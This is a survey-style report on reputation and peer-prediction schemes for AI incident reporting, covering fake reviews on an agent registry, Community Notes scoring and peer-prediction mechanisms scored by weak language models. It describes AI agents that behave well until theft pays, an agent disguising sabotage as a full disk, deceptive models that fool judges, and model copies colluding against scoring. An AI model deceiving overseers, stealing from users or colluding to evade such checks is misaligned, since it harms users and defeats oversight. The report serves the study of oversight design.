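A review without evidence could still come from a real customer, so the researchers checked the payment histories of reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

Most agents have so few reviews that one more can change their rating substantially. To raise an agent's average from *m* to a threshold *τ* when it has *n* ratings and the maximum is 100, an attacker needs

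*k* = *n* × (*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median agent needs only one, so lifting it past 90 costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

The real registry doesn't enforce the maximum score of 100. Its most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Reviewers also use the same field for star ratings, yes/no answers and revenue in dollars, so the overall average often has no clear meaning.

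The registry is only meant to store feedback. Its designers warn in the specification that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and they expect users to choose which reviewers to trust. But users would need systems for rating reviewers to do this, and Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist.

The Sybil figures are less certain than the costs. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. This method could also link strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. However, the largest groups also gave near-identical scores to long lists of agents, which looks automated. Among agents that still had other reviews after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's rating by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB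 Smart Chain.

Nobody has measured how much harm these reviews have done, and there may be little to steal so far. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of a fake review, which would be the same for an agent handling millions of dollars.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. Proof of payment alone would probably deter few attackers. Shen and colleagues found that the median payment through one popular system on Base was $0.0012, so a fake customer could buy a genuine receipt for about a tenth of a cent. The requirement would also exclude many honest reporters of AI misbehaviour, such as a stranger who receives malicious files from an agent they never paid.

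### Newcomers and discarded names

A newcomer to EscRepVote starts with a reputation of 2/3, so anyone below that level gains by registering under a new name. This is another gap in the system, and the experiments could not reveal it because no agent could leave and come back. The reporter with ten valid reports and three false ones would need 26 more valid reports to return to 2/3, but could get there immediately by opening a new account. In practice, nobody's reputation can stay below a newcomer's for long unless new accounts are hard to get.

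New identities are easy to create on ERC-8004. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registered agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses averaged barely more than one agent each, while 54 addresses on Avalanche averaged 33.5. A limit on registrations per address would stop the Avalanche pattern but have almost no effect on BNB Smart Chain. Reviewers don't have to register at all, so they have no bad record to escape.

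Giving newcomers less weight reduces the benefit of a new name but penalises honest beginners. If EscRepVote started newcomers at 1/3, a single report from a first-time witness would no longer trigger a check, but a liar with two accounts could still trigger one. A starting weight of zero would prevent that, but then newcomers could never get a case checked or earn a record on their own.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for AI agents that sell services. An agent's standing consists of how good its ratings are and how much evidence supports them. Better standing brings in more business. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it. After a theft it can restart under a new name with very low standing.

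A good reputation has two opposite effects in this model. It gives the agent more future income to lose, but it also gives it more money to steal. If reputation changes very slowly and the agent posts no bond, the direction of the overall effect depends on whether

*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

Here *θ* is the share of the entrusted money that the agent can steal, *f* is the honest fee per dollar, and *β* is how much the agent values a dollar next period compared with one now. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. When *θ* exceeds this value, a better reputation makes theft more tempting.

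The paper's numerical examples use *θ* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06. With *β* = 0.95, the fees are worth 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 per dollar of business, so reputation encourages honesty. With *β* = 0.9, they are worth only 0.6, and under the paper's other values (a restart cost of 0.05 and a new name that attracts 1% of the maximum business), the agent does better by stealing once its business passes about 45% of the maximum. Until then it does better by behaving perfectly, so its record gives no warning of the theft.

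The model's reasoning about sellers also applies to reporters. A reporter whose word can settle a case has more to gain from a false report, and one who plans to leave soon has a low *β*. It is therefore safer to give great influence to an employee who expects to be reporting for twenty years than to an anonymous account that might vanish tomorrow, even if their records are identical.

Gatta and colleagues also found, in their numerical results, that forcing an agent to start again under a new name after a theft generally deterred theft better than letting it keep part of its old standing. Starting again deters theft if it is slow and painful, but that also makes the system hard on honest newcomers. Bonds can deter theft without relying on reputation, but they exclude people who have no money.

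In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose a way to limit how much an attacker can gain from fake identities. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment can go through only if a chain of trust connects the two parties. If honest participants extend $10 of trust to each of an attacker's two accounts, they risk no more than $20 in total, even if the attacker creates 1,000 more accounts that all trust one another. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

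A newcomer joins this network by paying a fee to one of a set of accounts that everyone assumes to be honest. Somebody has to choose those accounts, so the design brings back a form of central authority. For incident reports, the equivalent might be a few established organisations that each vouch for a limited number of new reporters. This would suit professional researchers better than someone who witnesses one serious incident and knows nobody in the field.

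### Standing in X's Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, starts newcomers on easier work. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Under X's published rules, new volunteers can only rate notes until they earn five points. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when their ratings contradict it. Only ratings made before the status becomes public count, so people can't earn points by copying a known result. X also requires a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, so a volunteer who abandons an account can't quickly replace it with a new one.

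The software doesn't simply count votes. It models each rating as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

where *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's. If people on one political side love a note and the other side hates it, the last term explains most of the ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. A note normally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear as helpful, so it needs support from people who usually disagree.

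After a first calculation, the software drops raters who matched the outcome less than 66% of the time, then recalculates the results. The threshold is almost the same as RepVote's, and it also has no escalating penalty. A group could therefore rate honestly on two thirds of notes, where it doesn't care about the result, and vote as a bloc on the rest without being dropped.

Unlike Ye and Steinhardt's schemes, Community Notes has no verifier to determine the right answer, so raters earn standing by predicting what the other raters will conclude. As in *TRUST*, someone who is right when most people are wrong loses standing. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder for one side to control the result. But many notes never reach a final status, often because the two sides disagree, and these notes don't affect anyone's record. If an AI developer's supporters and critics rated incident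 reports this way, neither group could easily get a false accusation accepted, but the supporters could keep a true one undecided by consistently rating it unhelpful, without losing standing.

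## Peer prediction: scoring reports against one another

Community Notes and *TRUST* both score people by how well they agree with others. An office that can never check what an AI did has few other ways to score them, but rewarding agreement discourages honest people from reporting rare events. Peer prediction replaces agreement with a statistical relation between reports, chosen so that people score best by reporting the truth.

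### Why paying for agreement hides rare events

Suppose an office asks two observers to review the same session of an AI agent without talking to each other. The agent misbehaves in 10% of sessions. When it does, each observer sees something bad 80% of the time. When it doesn't, each mistakenly sees something bad 10% of the time. Their errors are independent. Each reports "bad" or "fine", and the office pays each of them $1 if the reports match.

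An observer sees something bad in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of sessions. The agent really misbehaved in 0.08/0.17, or 47%, of those. The chance that the other observer saw something bad too is therefore

0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.43

So an observer who saw something bad can expect 43 cents for reporting it and 57 cents for saying "fine". In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Always saying "fine" is an equilibrium that earns each observer $1 per session, compared with 81 cents if both are honest, and the office never hears about any misbehaviour.

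*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for reports that nobody can check. The simplest is a computer game that rewarded two players when their labels for an image matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Such a game rewards expert knowledge only when the other player shares it.

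### Paying more for rare answers

One repair is to pay more for matching on a rare answer. If the office pays $1 divided by the answer's usual frequency, a match on "bad" pays 1/0.17 = $5.88 and a match on "fine" pays 1/0.83 = $1.20. If the other observer is honest, the expected payments are:

| | Says "bad" | Says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw something bad | $2.53 | $0.69 |
| Saw nothing bad | $0.69 | $1.06 |

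Honesty is now best in both cases. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule, called peer truth serum. It works whenever seeing an answer makes it more likely that the other person saw it too. For yes/no reports, this only requires the observers' impressions to be positively correlated, whereas paying for plain agreement also requires each observer to expect the other to agree more than half the time.

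But if the frequencies are fixed in advance, two observers who always say "bad" each earn $5.88 per session, compared with $1.31 for reporting honestly. If the office instead recalculated the frequencies from the reports it receives, "bad" would have a frequency of 100%, and a match would pay only $1, less than honest reporting. Recalculating requires reports on many cases, and once the office has those, it can address empty agreement more directly.

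### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, subtract the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of other, unrelated cases on which each observer said "bad", the score for a case is

(1 if the reports match, 0 if not) − [*b*₁*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂)]

Honest observers match in 80.6% of sessions. If each said "bad" at random 17% of the time, they would match in 0.17² + 0.83² = 71.8%. Honest observers therefore earn 0.806 − 0.718 = 0.088 points per session. Observers who always say "fine" match every time, but their expected match rate is also 1, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Always saying "bad" or tossing a coin also earns 0.

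Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives observers a higher reward. The office doesn't need to know how accurate each observer is, as long as they all do better than chance. The proof covers only yes/no reports. In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to reports with more than two possible answers, in a mechanism called Correlated Agreement. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it counts two answers as agreeing if observers give that pair of answers more often on the same case than on different cases. If one observer tends to say "minor fault" when another says "serious fault", the pair can count as a match. The office must know or estimate which answers tend to occur together.

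Rare misbehaviour makes these rewards very small. If the agent misbehaves with probability *π*, and observers see something bad with probability *h* when it does and *f* when it doesn't, the honest score is

2*π*(1 − *π*)(*h* − *f*)²

If misbehaviour occurs in 10% of sessions, reviewing a session gains an observer the 0.088 points found above. If it occurs in one session in a thousand, the gain is 0.00098 points. If a review takes $10 worth of an observer's time, the office must pay at least $113 per point in the first case and more than $10,000 per point in the second, or observers will do better by not looking.

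### Treating a report as a forecast

The name "peer prediction" comes from an older method, described by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, that treats each report as a forecast of what someone else will say. In the example, a report of "bad" implies a 43% chance that the other observer will also say "bad", and a report of "fine" implies a 12% chance that the other observer will say "bad". The office uses a proper scoring rule to score the implied forecast against the other observer's report.

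If the office pays $1 minus the Brier score, someone who saw something bad expects 75 cents for saying so and 66 cents for saying "fine". Someone who saw nothing bad expects 90 cents for "fine" and 80 cents for "bad". So honesty is an equilibrium. The method needs only one case and one answer from each person.

But the office must know the rate of misbehaviour and the observers' error rates to work out the 43% and the 12%. If it wrongly believes that the agent misbehaves in half of all sessions, it will calculate that "bad" implies 72% and "fine" implies 23%. An observer who saw something bad may correctly estimate the chance at 43%. That estimate is closer to 23% than to 72%, so the observer earns more by saying "fine".

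Miller and colleagues suggested estimating these figures from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people were honest without the mechanism, the office doesn't need it, and if they weren't, the office can't get the right figures from their ratings. The objection is serious for AI incidents because nobody knows how common misbehaviour is among reported cases.

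Witkowski and Parkes instead ask each observer for two forecasts of another observer's report, one before reviewing the case and one after. In the example, an observer would first forecast 17%. If the forecast then rises to 43%, the office can infer that the observer saw something bad, and if it falls to 12%, that they did not. The office scores both forecasts and doesn't need to know the observers' initial beliefs, which can differ. The method suits auditors whom the office assigns to a case, but not a witness who contacts the office because they have already seen something.

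Even if the office has the right figures, honesty may not be the most profitable equilibrium. Under the original method, two observers who always say "fine" earn 99 cents per session, while honest observers earn 87 cents. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) cites the information the office needs and the profitable alternatives to honesty as the main reasons such mechanisms are rarely used in practice.

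### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Everyone gives an answer and also estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The first part of the score is

ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The second part rewards accurate predictions.

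Suppose a large crowd reviews a session in which the agent misbehaved. About 80% see something bad and predict that 43% of the crowd will answer "bad". The other 20% predict 12%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 33%, so "bad" scores ln(0.80/0.33) = 0.88. "Fine" scores −1.14, because far fewer people said it than the crowd predicted. In a session without misbehaviour, "bad" scores −0.29 and "fine" scores 0.06.

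An observer doesn't know which kind of session it is. Someone who saw something bad puts the chance of misbehaviour at 47%, and so expects a score of 0.26 for reporting "bad" and −0.50 for reporting "fine". The honest report has the higher expected score even though this person expects most of the others to say "fine". Rewarding agreement fails in that situation.

Prelec's original method doesn't require the office to have figures of its own, but it does require a large crowd whose members start with the same beliefs. Lehmann points out that an office could easily use the predictions to check whether members share starting beliefs, but that no study has reported doing so, and that people in published datasets often start with very different beliefs. The original method would be of little use in the logging case, which has five reporters, but later versions work with as few as two or three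 people.

### Kong's determinant score

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, gets a stronger guarantee from a small number of cases. Two observers review the same cases, which the office divides into two groups. For each group, it counts how often they gave each combination of answers and calculates

(both "bad") × (both "fine") − (only the first "bad") × (only the second "bad")

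This is the determinant of the two-by-two table of answers. The payment is the product of the two groups' determinants.

Suppose the observers review ten cases, five in each group. In the first group, both say "bad" in one case, both say "fine" in three, and only the first observer says "bad" in the other. The determinant is 1 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 3. In the second group, both say "bad" in two cases, both say "fine" in two, and only the second observer says "bad" in the other, so the determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 1 = 4. The score is 3 × 4 = 12 points. If either observer always said "fine", both determinants would be 0 and neither observer would score any points.

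Kong proves that honest reporting gives an observer the highest expected payment whatever the other observer does. If the other observer is honest and the two observers' impressions are related, honesty has a strictly higher expected payment than any other strategy except swapping the two labels in every report. Swapping earns the same because it flips the sign of both determinants, which leaves their product unchanged.

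The proof needs twice as many cases as there are possible answers, so yes/no reports need four. Earlier mechanisms with this guarantee needed an unlimited number of cases. Some of them use Shannon's mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), these mechanisms have no exact unbiased version for any fixed number of cases.

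Four cases are enough for the incentive to favor honesty, but the incentive is weak. With the example's figures, the expected payment is only 0.008 points, and the payment is zero 98% of the time. An office would need many more cases before observers noticed any connection between their honesty and their pay.

Kong's score can also help an office decide whom to believe. If at least three observers are informative and their errors are independent, the expected difference between two observers' scores is proportional to the difference in how closely their reports track the truth. An office could therefore rank observers without resolving any cases, though it would again need many cases to rank them reliably.

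| Mechanism | What observers provide | What the office must know | What honesty earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | One answer | Rate of misbehaviour and observers' accuracy | The most, if the others are honest |
| Witkowski and Parkes | Forecasts before and after the review | Nothing about observers' beliefs | The most, if the others are honest |
| Prelec | An answer and a prediction of everyone's answers | Nothing, but the crowd must be large and share its initial beliefs | The most, if the others are honest |
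| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Answers on several similar cases | That observers do better than chance | As much as any equilibrium can |
| Kong | Answers on at least four similar cases | Nothing | At least as much as any other strategy, whatever the others do |

The last two also assume that the cases look alike in advance and that observers don't communicate. Kong further assumes that observers use the same strategy on every case. An office that handles both password errors and suspected sabotage would violate the assumption that cases look alike, so it would have to score each kind separately.

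### What people did when researchers tried it

The best-known experiment went badly for peer prediction. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,988 people online to play a game about Halloween. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy from a house that gave out both in unknown proportions. A clown then asked which kind they had, and paid them according to their own claim and the other players' claims. The tutorial explained that the clown couldn't check and that players could claim either kind. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds, and players could see earlier claims but couldn't talk.

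The researchers tried four payment rules based on peer prediction. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat payment.

| Payment rule | Honesty pays | Everyone making the same claim pays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared claim pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone making the $1.50 claim |
| Both shared claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games settled on the commoner candy |
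| Shared claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Shared claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first rule, only 8% of games began with everyone making the best-paid claim, so players learned to coordinate without communicating. Honest reporting prevailed in about 5% of games. In the second version, players said afterwards that they had deliberately settled on the candy the others were more likely to have.

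The result for the fourth rule is the most troubling, because that rule removed the obvious reason to coordinate. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes changing the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, in the hope that people will then choose it. In the Halloween game, honesty paid more than three times as much as a shared claim, but players did not settle on it in any game. Many players may not have worked out which strategy was best.

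Lehmann replies that the game favoured the flat payment because it was unusually easy to manipulate and honesty took no effort. Reviewing an AI agent's logs does take effort, and a flat payment gives people no reason to do it well. This reply is fair, but it also means that an office shouldn't offer peer-prediction payments to witnesses who already know what they saw.

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, did require effort. People had to work out which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could draw a marble from it by doing an extra unpaid task. One group received a flat payment, another bet on what other people chose, and a third bet on the correct answer. The bets on other people produced more effort than the flat payment but less than the bets on the truth. The researchers explained the payments fully and gave no hint that honesty was best. In a second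 study, the same method increased admissions of breaking health guidance by 10%, though participants said they understood the task less well.

Tests of the Bayesian truth serum are harder to interpret because most of them never explained the scoring and just told people that honesty would earn them the most, a technique Lehmann calls the intimidation method. This works quite well. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people earned a little money for each name they claimed to recognise, and some of the names were made up. Telling them that honesty would earn them the most removed almost all the resulting exaggeration. In another of their experiments, people saw only their scores, not the message, and still claimed fewer made-up names as they went on, which is better evidence for the mechanism itself. Gao and colleagues cite a survey that is closer to reporting misbehaviour, in which psychologists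 admitted to more questionable research practices under the truth serum than in a control group.

But honesty pays best only if the mechanism's assumptions hold and everyone else is honest. If an office promised people reporting on a powerful company that honesty would pay best, it could lose their trust as soon as one honest reporter lost money.

The most encouraging result on accuracy comes from Karger and colleagues, whose study Lehmann also reviews. They asked 1,284 people to make ten forecasts. People paid for predicting what elite forecasters would say were about as accurate as those paid according to the real outcomes, and more accurate than those paid a flat amount. The elite forecasters were a separate group with a good record, so participants could reasonably treat their forecasts as a substitute for the truth. It is much less clear that the method would work if two ordinary groups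 had to predict each other.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these mechanisms for policy or business. Scoring people against the truth is better whenever the truth is available, even if there is only some chance that their reports will be checked.

### Observers who agree for the wrong reason

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not for coordinating on something irrelevant. If both observers say "bad" whenever the log has an odd number of lines, they always match. The formula subtracts a chance agreement of one half, so they get 0.5 points per session without reading the log's contents, nearly six times as much as honest observers. Under Kong's determinant score, they would on average get 32 times as much as honest observers. Kong mentions a similar trick in which people answer with the first letter of the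 question.

Strangers whom the office pairs at random would struggle to agree on such a rule. But observers can also end up following the same rule without agreeing on it, for instance by flagging every long log or every log containing the word "error". Copies of one AI model may do this more readily than people.

Another defence is to include someone trustworthy. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if there is any chance that each case has a trusted observer who is right more than half the time, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The office doesn't need to know who that observer is. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for networks in which some participants measure the service that another provides.

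This defence is weaker than it sounds, because Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't account for shared cues like the number of lines. If a share *t* of an observer's partners are trusted and the rest follow the odd-lines rule, the observer scores 0.5 × (1 − *t*) by following the rule and 0.088 × *t* by reporting honestly. Honest reporting scores higher only if *t* exceeds 85%, and an office with that many trusted observers would hardly need the others.

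In a Sybil attack, one person with two accounts can easily make their own reports match. Milionis and colleagues find that in the networks they study, no mechanism can generally resist collusion, including by a provider that secretly controls some of its own observers. They conclude that the network has to deal with collusion in other ways, such as restricting who can join. For an AI reporting office, that would mean checking who the observers are and whether the developer pays them.

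Honest observers can also share a bias. Suppose a specialist recognises a kind of sabotage that the other observers can't see. They will say "bad" only 10% of the time, their usual rate of false alarms, which is below the formula's baseline of 17%. On average, the specialist therefore loses 0.07 points by saying "bad" and gains 0.07 by saying "fine". As with the Iberian lynx, the mechanism rewards experts for hiding what only they can see.

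The Bayesian truth serum handles this somewhat better. If a fifth of a large crowd are specialists who recognise the sabotage, and the others raise false alarms at their usual rate, 28% will say "bad". If the crowd predicted only 19%, "bad" scores ln(0.28/0.19) = 0.39 even though most people said "fine". But a single specialist would barely change the share of people saying "bad", and so would still lose by reporting the sabotage.

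The accused AI may also cause the shared error. Milionis and colleagues let the observed party manipulate what the observers see, and show that honest reporting can be a strict equilibrium only if no manipulation makes two different truths look exactly the same. For example, a device can delay its replies to appear further away than it is, but it can't appear nearer, so observers on all sides of it can establish where it is. In the logging case, if an agent can make sabotage look exactly like a full disk, no payment rule can make the observers' reports distinguish the two. The office would need evidence that the agent can't alter, such as a log on another machine.

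### Observers who gain from the verdict

All these mechanisms assume that observers care only about their scores. In the example, saying "fine" after seeing something bad lowers an observer's score by 0.52 points on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. At $113 per point, which is just enough to pay for the effort, the lie costs the observer $59.

The fund in the logging case would gain $5,000 from lowering the chance of an adverse verdict by one percentage point. To deter it from lying, the office would have to pay about $9,600 per scoring point. When two honest observers disagreed, as they do in 19% of sessions, each would lose about $6,900. The office could add a fixed payment so that nobody lost money, but each report would then cost it about $7,800 on average.

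Goel and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in a model where reporters have something to gain from the overall result. According to Milionis and colleagues, the model uses payments between reporters to overcome those outside incentives, and gives stronger results if some reporters are honest regardless of money. To set such payments for AI incidents, an office would have to know roughly how much each reporter stands to gain. Few investors or rival developers would volunteer this, and if a reporter hid a large stake, the payments would be too small to outweigh it.

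The theory behind the marble experiment is more encouraging. Lehmann reports that Baillon and colleagues find that larger rewards always make people more truthful, even when they have reasons to lie, but that those reasons also lead people to gather less information. In practice, small payments might overcome mild embarrassment or laziness, but they won't outweigh half a million dollars of shares or an employee's fear of losing a job.

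The problem is worst when many observers gain from the same verdict. If everyone else always says "fine" because they own the developer's shares, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives the one honest observer an average score of zero, which is what any other strategy would earn. Peer prediction can therefore do little to help an office whose reporters are mostly the developer's staff and investors.

### Evidence that doesn't fit a yes or a no

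The example assumed that an observer sees either something bad or nothing bad. Real evidence comes in degrees, and the observer has to decide how much is enough to say "bad". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this can undermine mechanisms that work well in theory.

In their main example, each observer's evidence is a number, the sum of a shared component and a personal error, both following a standard bell curve. Suppose the office asks observers to say "bad" when their number exceeds 0.1, and pays them simply for agreeing. An observer who sees 0.11 should say "bad", but thinks there is only a 48% chance that another observer's number is above 0.1, so "fine" pays better. Once people just above the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13. People just above 0.13 then switch for the same reason, and so on until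 everybody says "fine". If the office had started with a threshold just below zero, everyone would have ended up saying "bad".

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse, but in many cases it leaves only one stable threshold, which the office can't choose. In the bell-curve example, that threshold is zero, so observers end up calling half of all sessions "bad". Suppose the office wants them to flag only the worst 10%. An observer whose evidence falls just short of that threshold expects another observer to say "bad" about 23% of the time. Because this is more than the usual 10%, saying "bad" gives a higher expected score. Observers then lower their threshold step by step until it reaches zero. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits in Kong's determinant score and in a version of the Bayesian truth serum for small groups.

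Their remedy is to ask for more detail than the verdict needs. Observers answer "low", "medium" or "high", and the office scores these answers with Correlated Agreement, then decides which ones count as "bad". This gives the office a wider choice of stable thresholds. An office that wants to know whether an agent "deliberately" disabled its logging should therefore ask observers how strong the evidence is, and set the threshold itself.

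### Observers who dislike risk or need a bonus

Most of the guarantees concern average scores, but people may care about more than the average. A contractor who loses the job after one bad month will avoid risk, while someone who earns a bonus only for an exceptional score will seek it.

Peer truth serum fails with both kinds of people. In the example, honest observers earn the top payment of $5.88 only when both say "bad", which happens in 7.3% of sessions. Someone who always says "bad" earns it in 17%. That strategy pays less on average ($1.00, against $1.31 for honesty), but it suits someone who needs a high score on one case to get a bonus. Someone who can't afford to earn nothing does better by always saying "fine", which earns a payment in 83% of sessions, against 81% for honesty.

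Zhang and colleagues look for mechanisms in which honesty gives a reporter at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then be honest, whatever their attitude to risk. None of the existing mechanisms they examined achieves this without strong assumptions.

An easy fix is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize. Everyone then wants the highest possible chance, and so the highest average score. With a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule whose scores run from −1 to 1, a score of 0.088 becomes a 54.4% chance of the prize, while someone who always says "fine" has a 50% chance. The incentive is in the right direction, but a difference of 4.4 percentage points is hard to notice among so many random wins and losses.

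Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by dividing the cases into groups, running a separate lottery for each and averaging the results. For yes/no reports, they also propose a mechanism called enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many "bad" reports each observer may have. If the office sets the number at 17 out of 100 and an observer says "bad" 30 times, the software changes 13 of those reports, chosen at random, to "fine" before it counts matches. Observers then gain nothing by favouring the more common answer. In most of the yes/no tests, the mechanism's scores responded more strongly to effort, relative to their noise, than those of the other mechanisms that work for any attitude to risk. This was true even when the software required equal numbers of each answer. With more than two possible answers, enforced agreement is no longer guaranteed to work for people who care about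 risk.

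## Peer prediction with AI models as the reporters

Peer prediction works best with many reports on similar cases from observers who can't communicate. Language models suit it because an office can cheaply run several of them separately on thousands of sessions. But a model usually writes a paragraph rather than a single word like "bad" or "fine", and two models reporting honestly almost never write the same paragraph. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) therefore scores one model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict what a third one wrote.

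### Scoring a written answer

The method works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately.
2. The software picks one participant as the source and another as the target. A further model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert although it may be very weak, makes the predictions.
3. The software reads off the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the expert doesn't have to write anything.
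4. It repeats this after showing the expert the source's answer.
5. The source scores ln(probability with the source's answer) − ln(probability without it).
6. The software repeats the process for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's scores.

The expert also gets three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, so it can learn how the two tend to differ.

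Suppose the expert knows how often the previous section's two observers say "bad". It puts the probability that the target will say "bad" at 17%, rising to 43% if the source says "bad" and falling to 12% if the source says "fine". If both say "bad", the source scores ln(0.43/0.17) = 0.93. An observer who saw something bad averages 0.18 for reporting it and −0.13 for saying "fine". An observer who saw nothing bad averages 0.01 for saying "fine" and −0.22 for saying "bad". If every observer always says "fine" and the expert knows this, they all score zero.

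Qiu and colleagues add that a well-informed answer can help predict worse ones, because someone who solves a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This might help the lone specialist from the previous section, but only if the expert understood the specialist's report well enough to work out what the others had missed.

### What the incentive proof requires

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. It also assumes that the other participants are honest, so it doesn't apply to one honest model among liars.

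A second theorem allows starting beliefs to differ, provided that the participants and experts come from the same population. With probability 1 − *δ*, nobody can then gain more than *ε* by being dishonest if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*) × ln((*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *A*/*δ*)

Here *I* limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, *L* limits how far the models' log-probabilities for an answer can differ, and *A* is the number of possible answers.

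In the two-observer example, *I* is about 0.93. If the models' estimates of how common an answer is differ by at most a factor of three, *L* is 1.1. An observer who always says "fine" gives up about 0.05 points per session, so an *ε* above that would be useless. With *δ* = 5%, the theorem then requires about 2,800 participants and 2,800 experts. With the same values, free text of up to about 1,000 characters would require more than three million of each.

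The theorem gives a number of models that is enough for the method to work, but far fewer may also be enough. Most of the experiments used a handful of participants and one expert, so their results are evidence about those particular models and don't demonstrate the theorem.

### Weak experts and strong liars

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, and the training didn't use an answer key. The Llama model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when a judge model graded the answers directly, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

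The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 fields. On the same set, the researchers compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert. Larger models generally scored higher. This shows that the method can distinguish better answers from worse ones even when very large models write them, but nobody had told these models to lie.

The main tests of lying used models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. Some copies were told to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. When the deceptive copies were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades distinguished them from honest copies less accurately than guessing would. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

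Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising result by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who understands a case needs little help from an informant to predict the defendant's answer, but one who doesn't has to rely on the informant. An honest informant then helps more and a dishonest one does more damage, so the difference between the two informants' scores grows.

Other results in the paper make the pattern look less reliable. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question:

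| Expert | Participants | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 billion parameters | 3 billion | 80% of questions |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 77% |
| 3 billion | 7 billion | 44% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 81% |

The best result came from an expert much larger than the participants, and the worst from one less than half their size. In another test, scores correlated with correct answers at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and choosing the best. That is sensible, but an office would still need some ground truth to do it.

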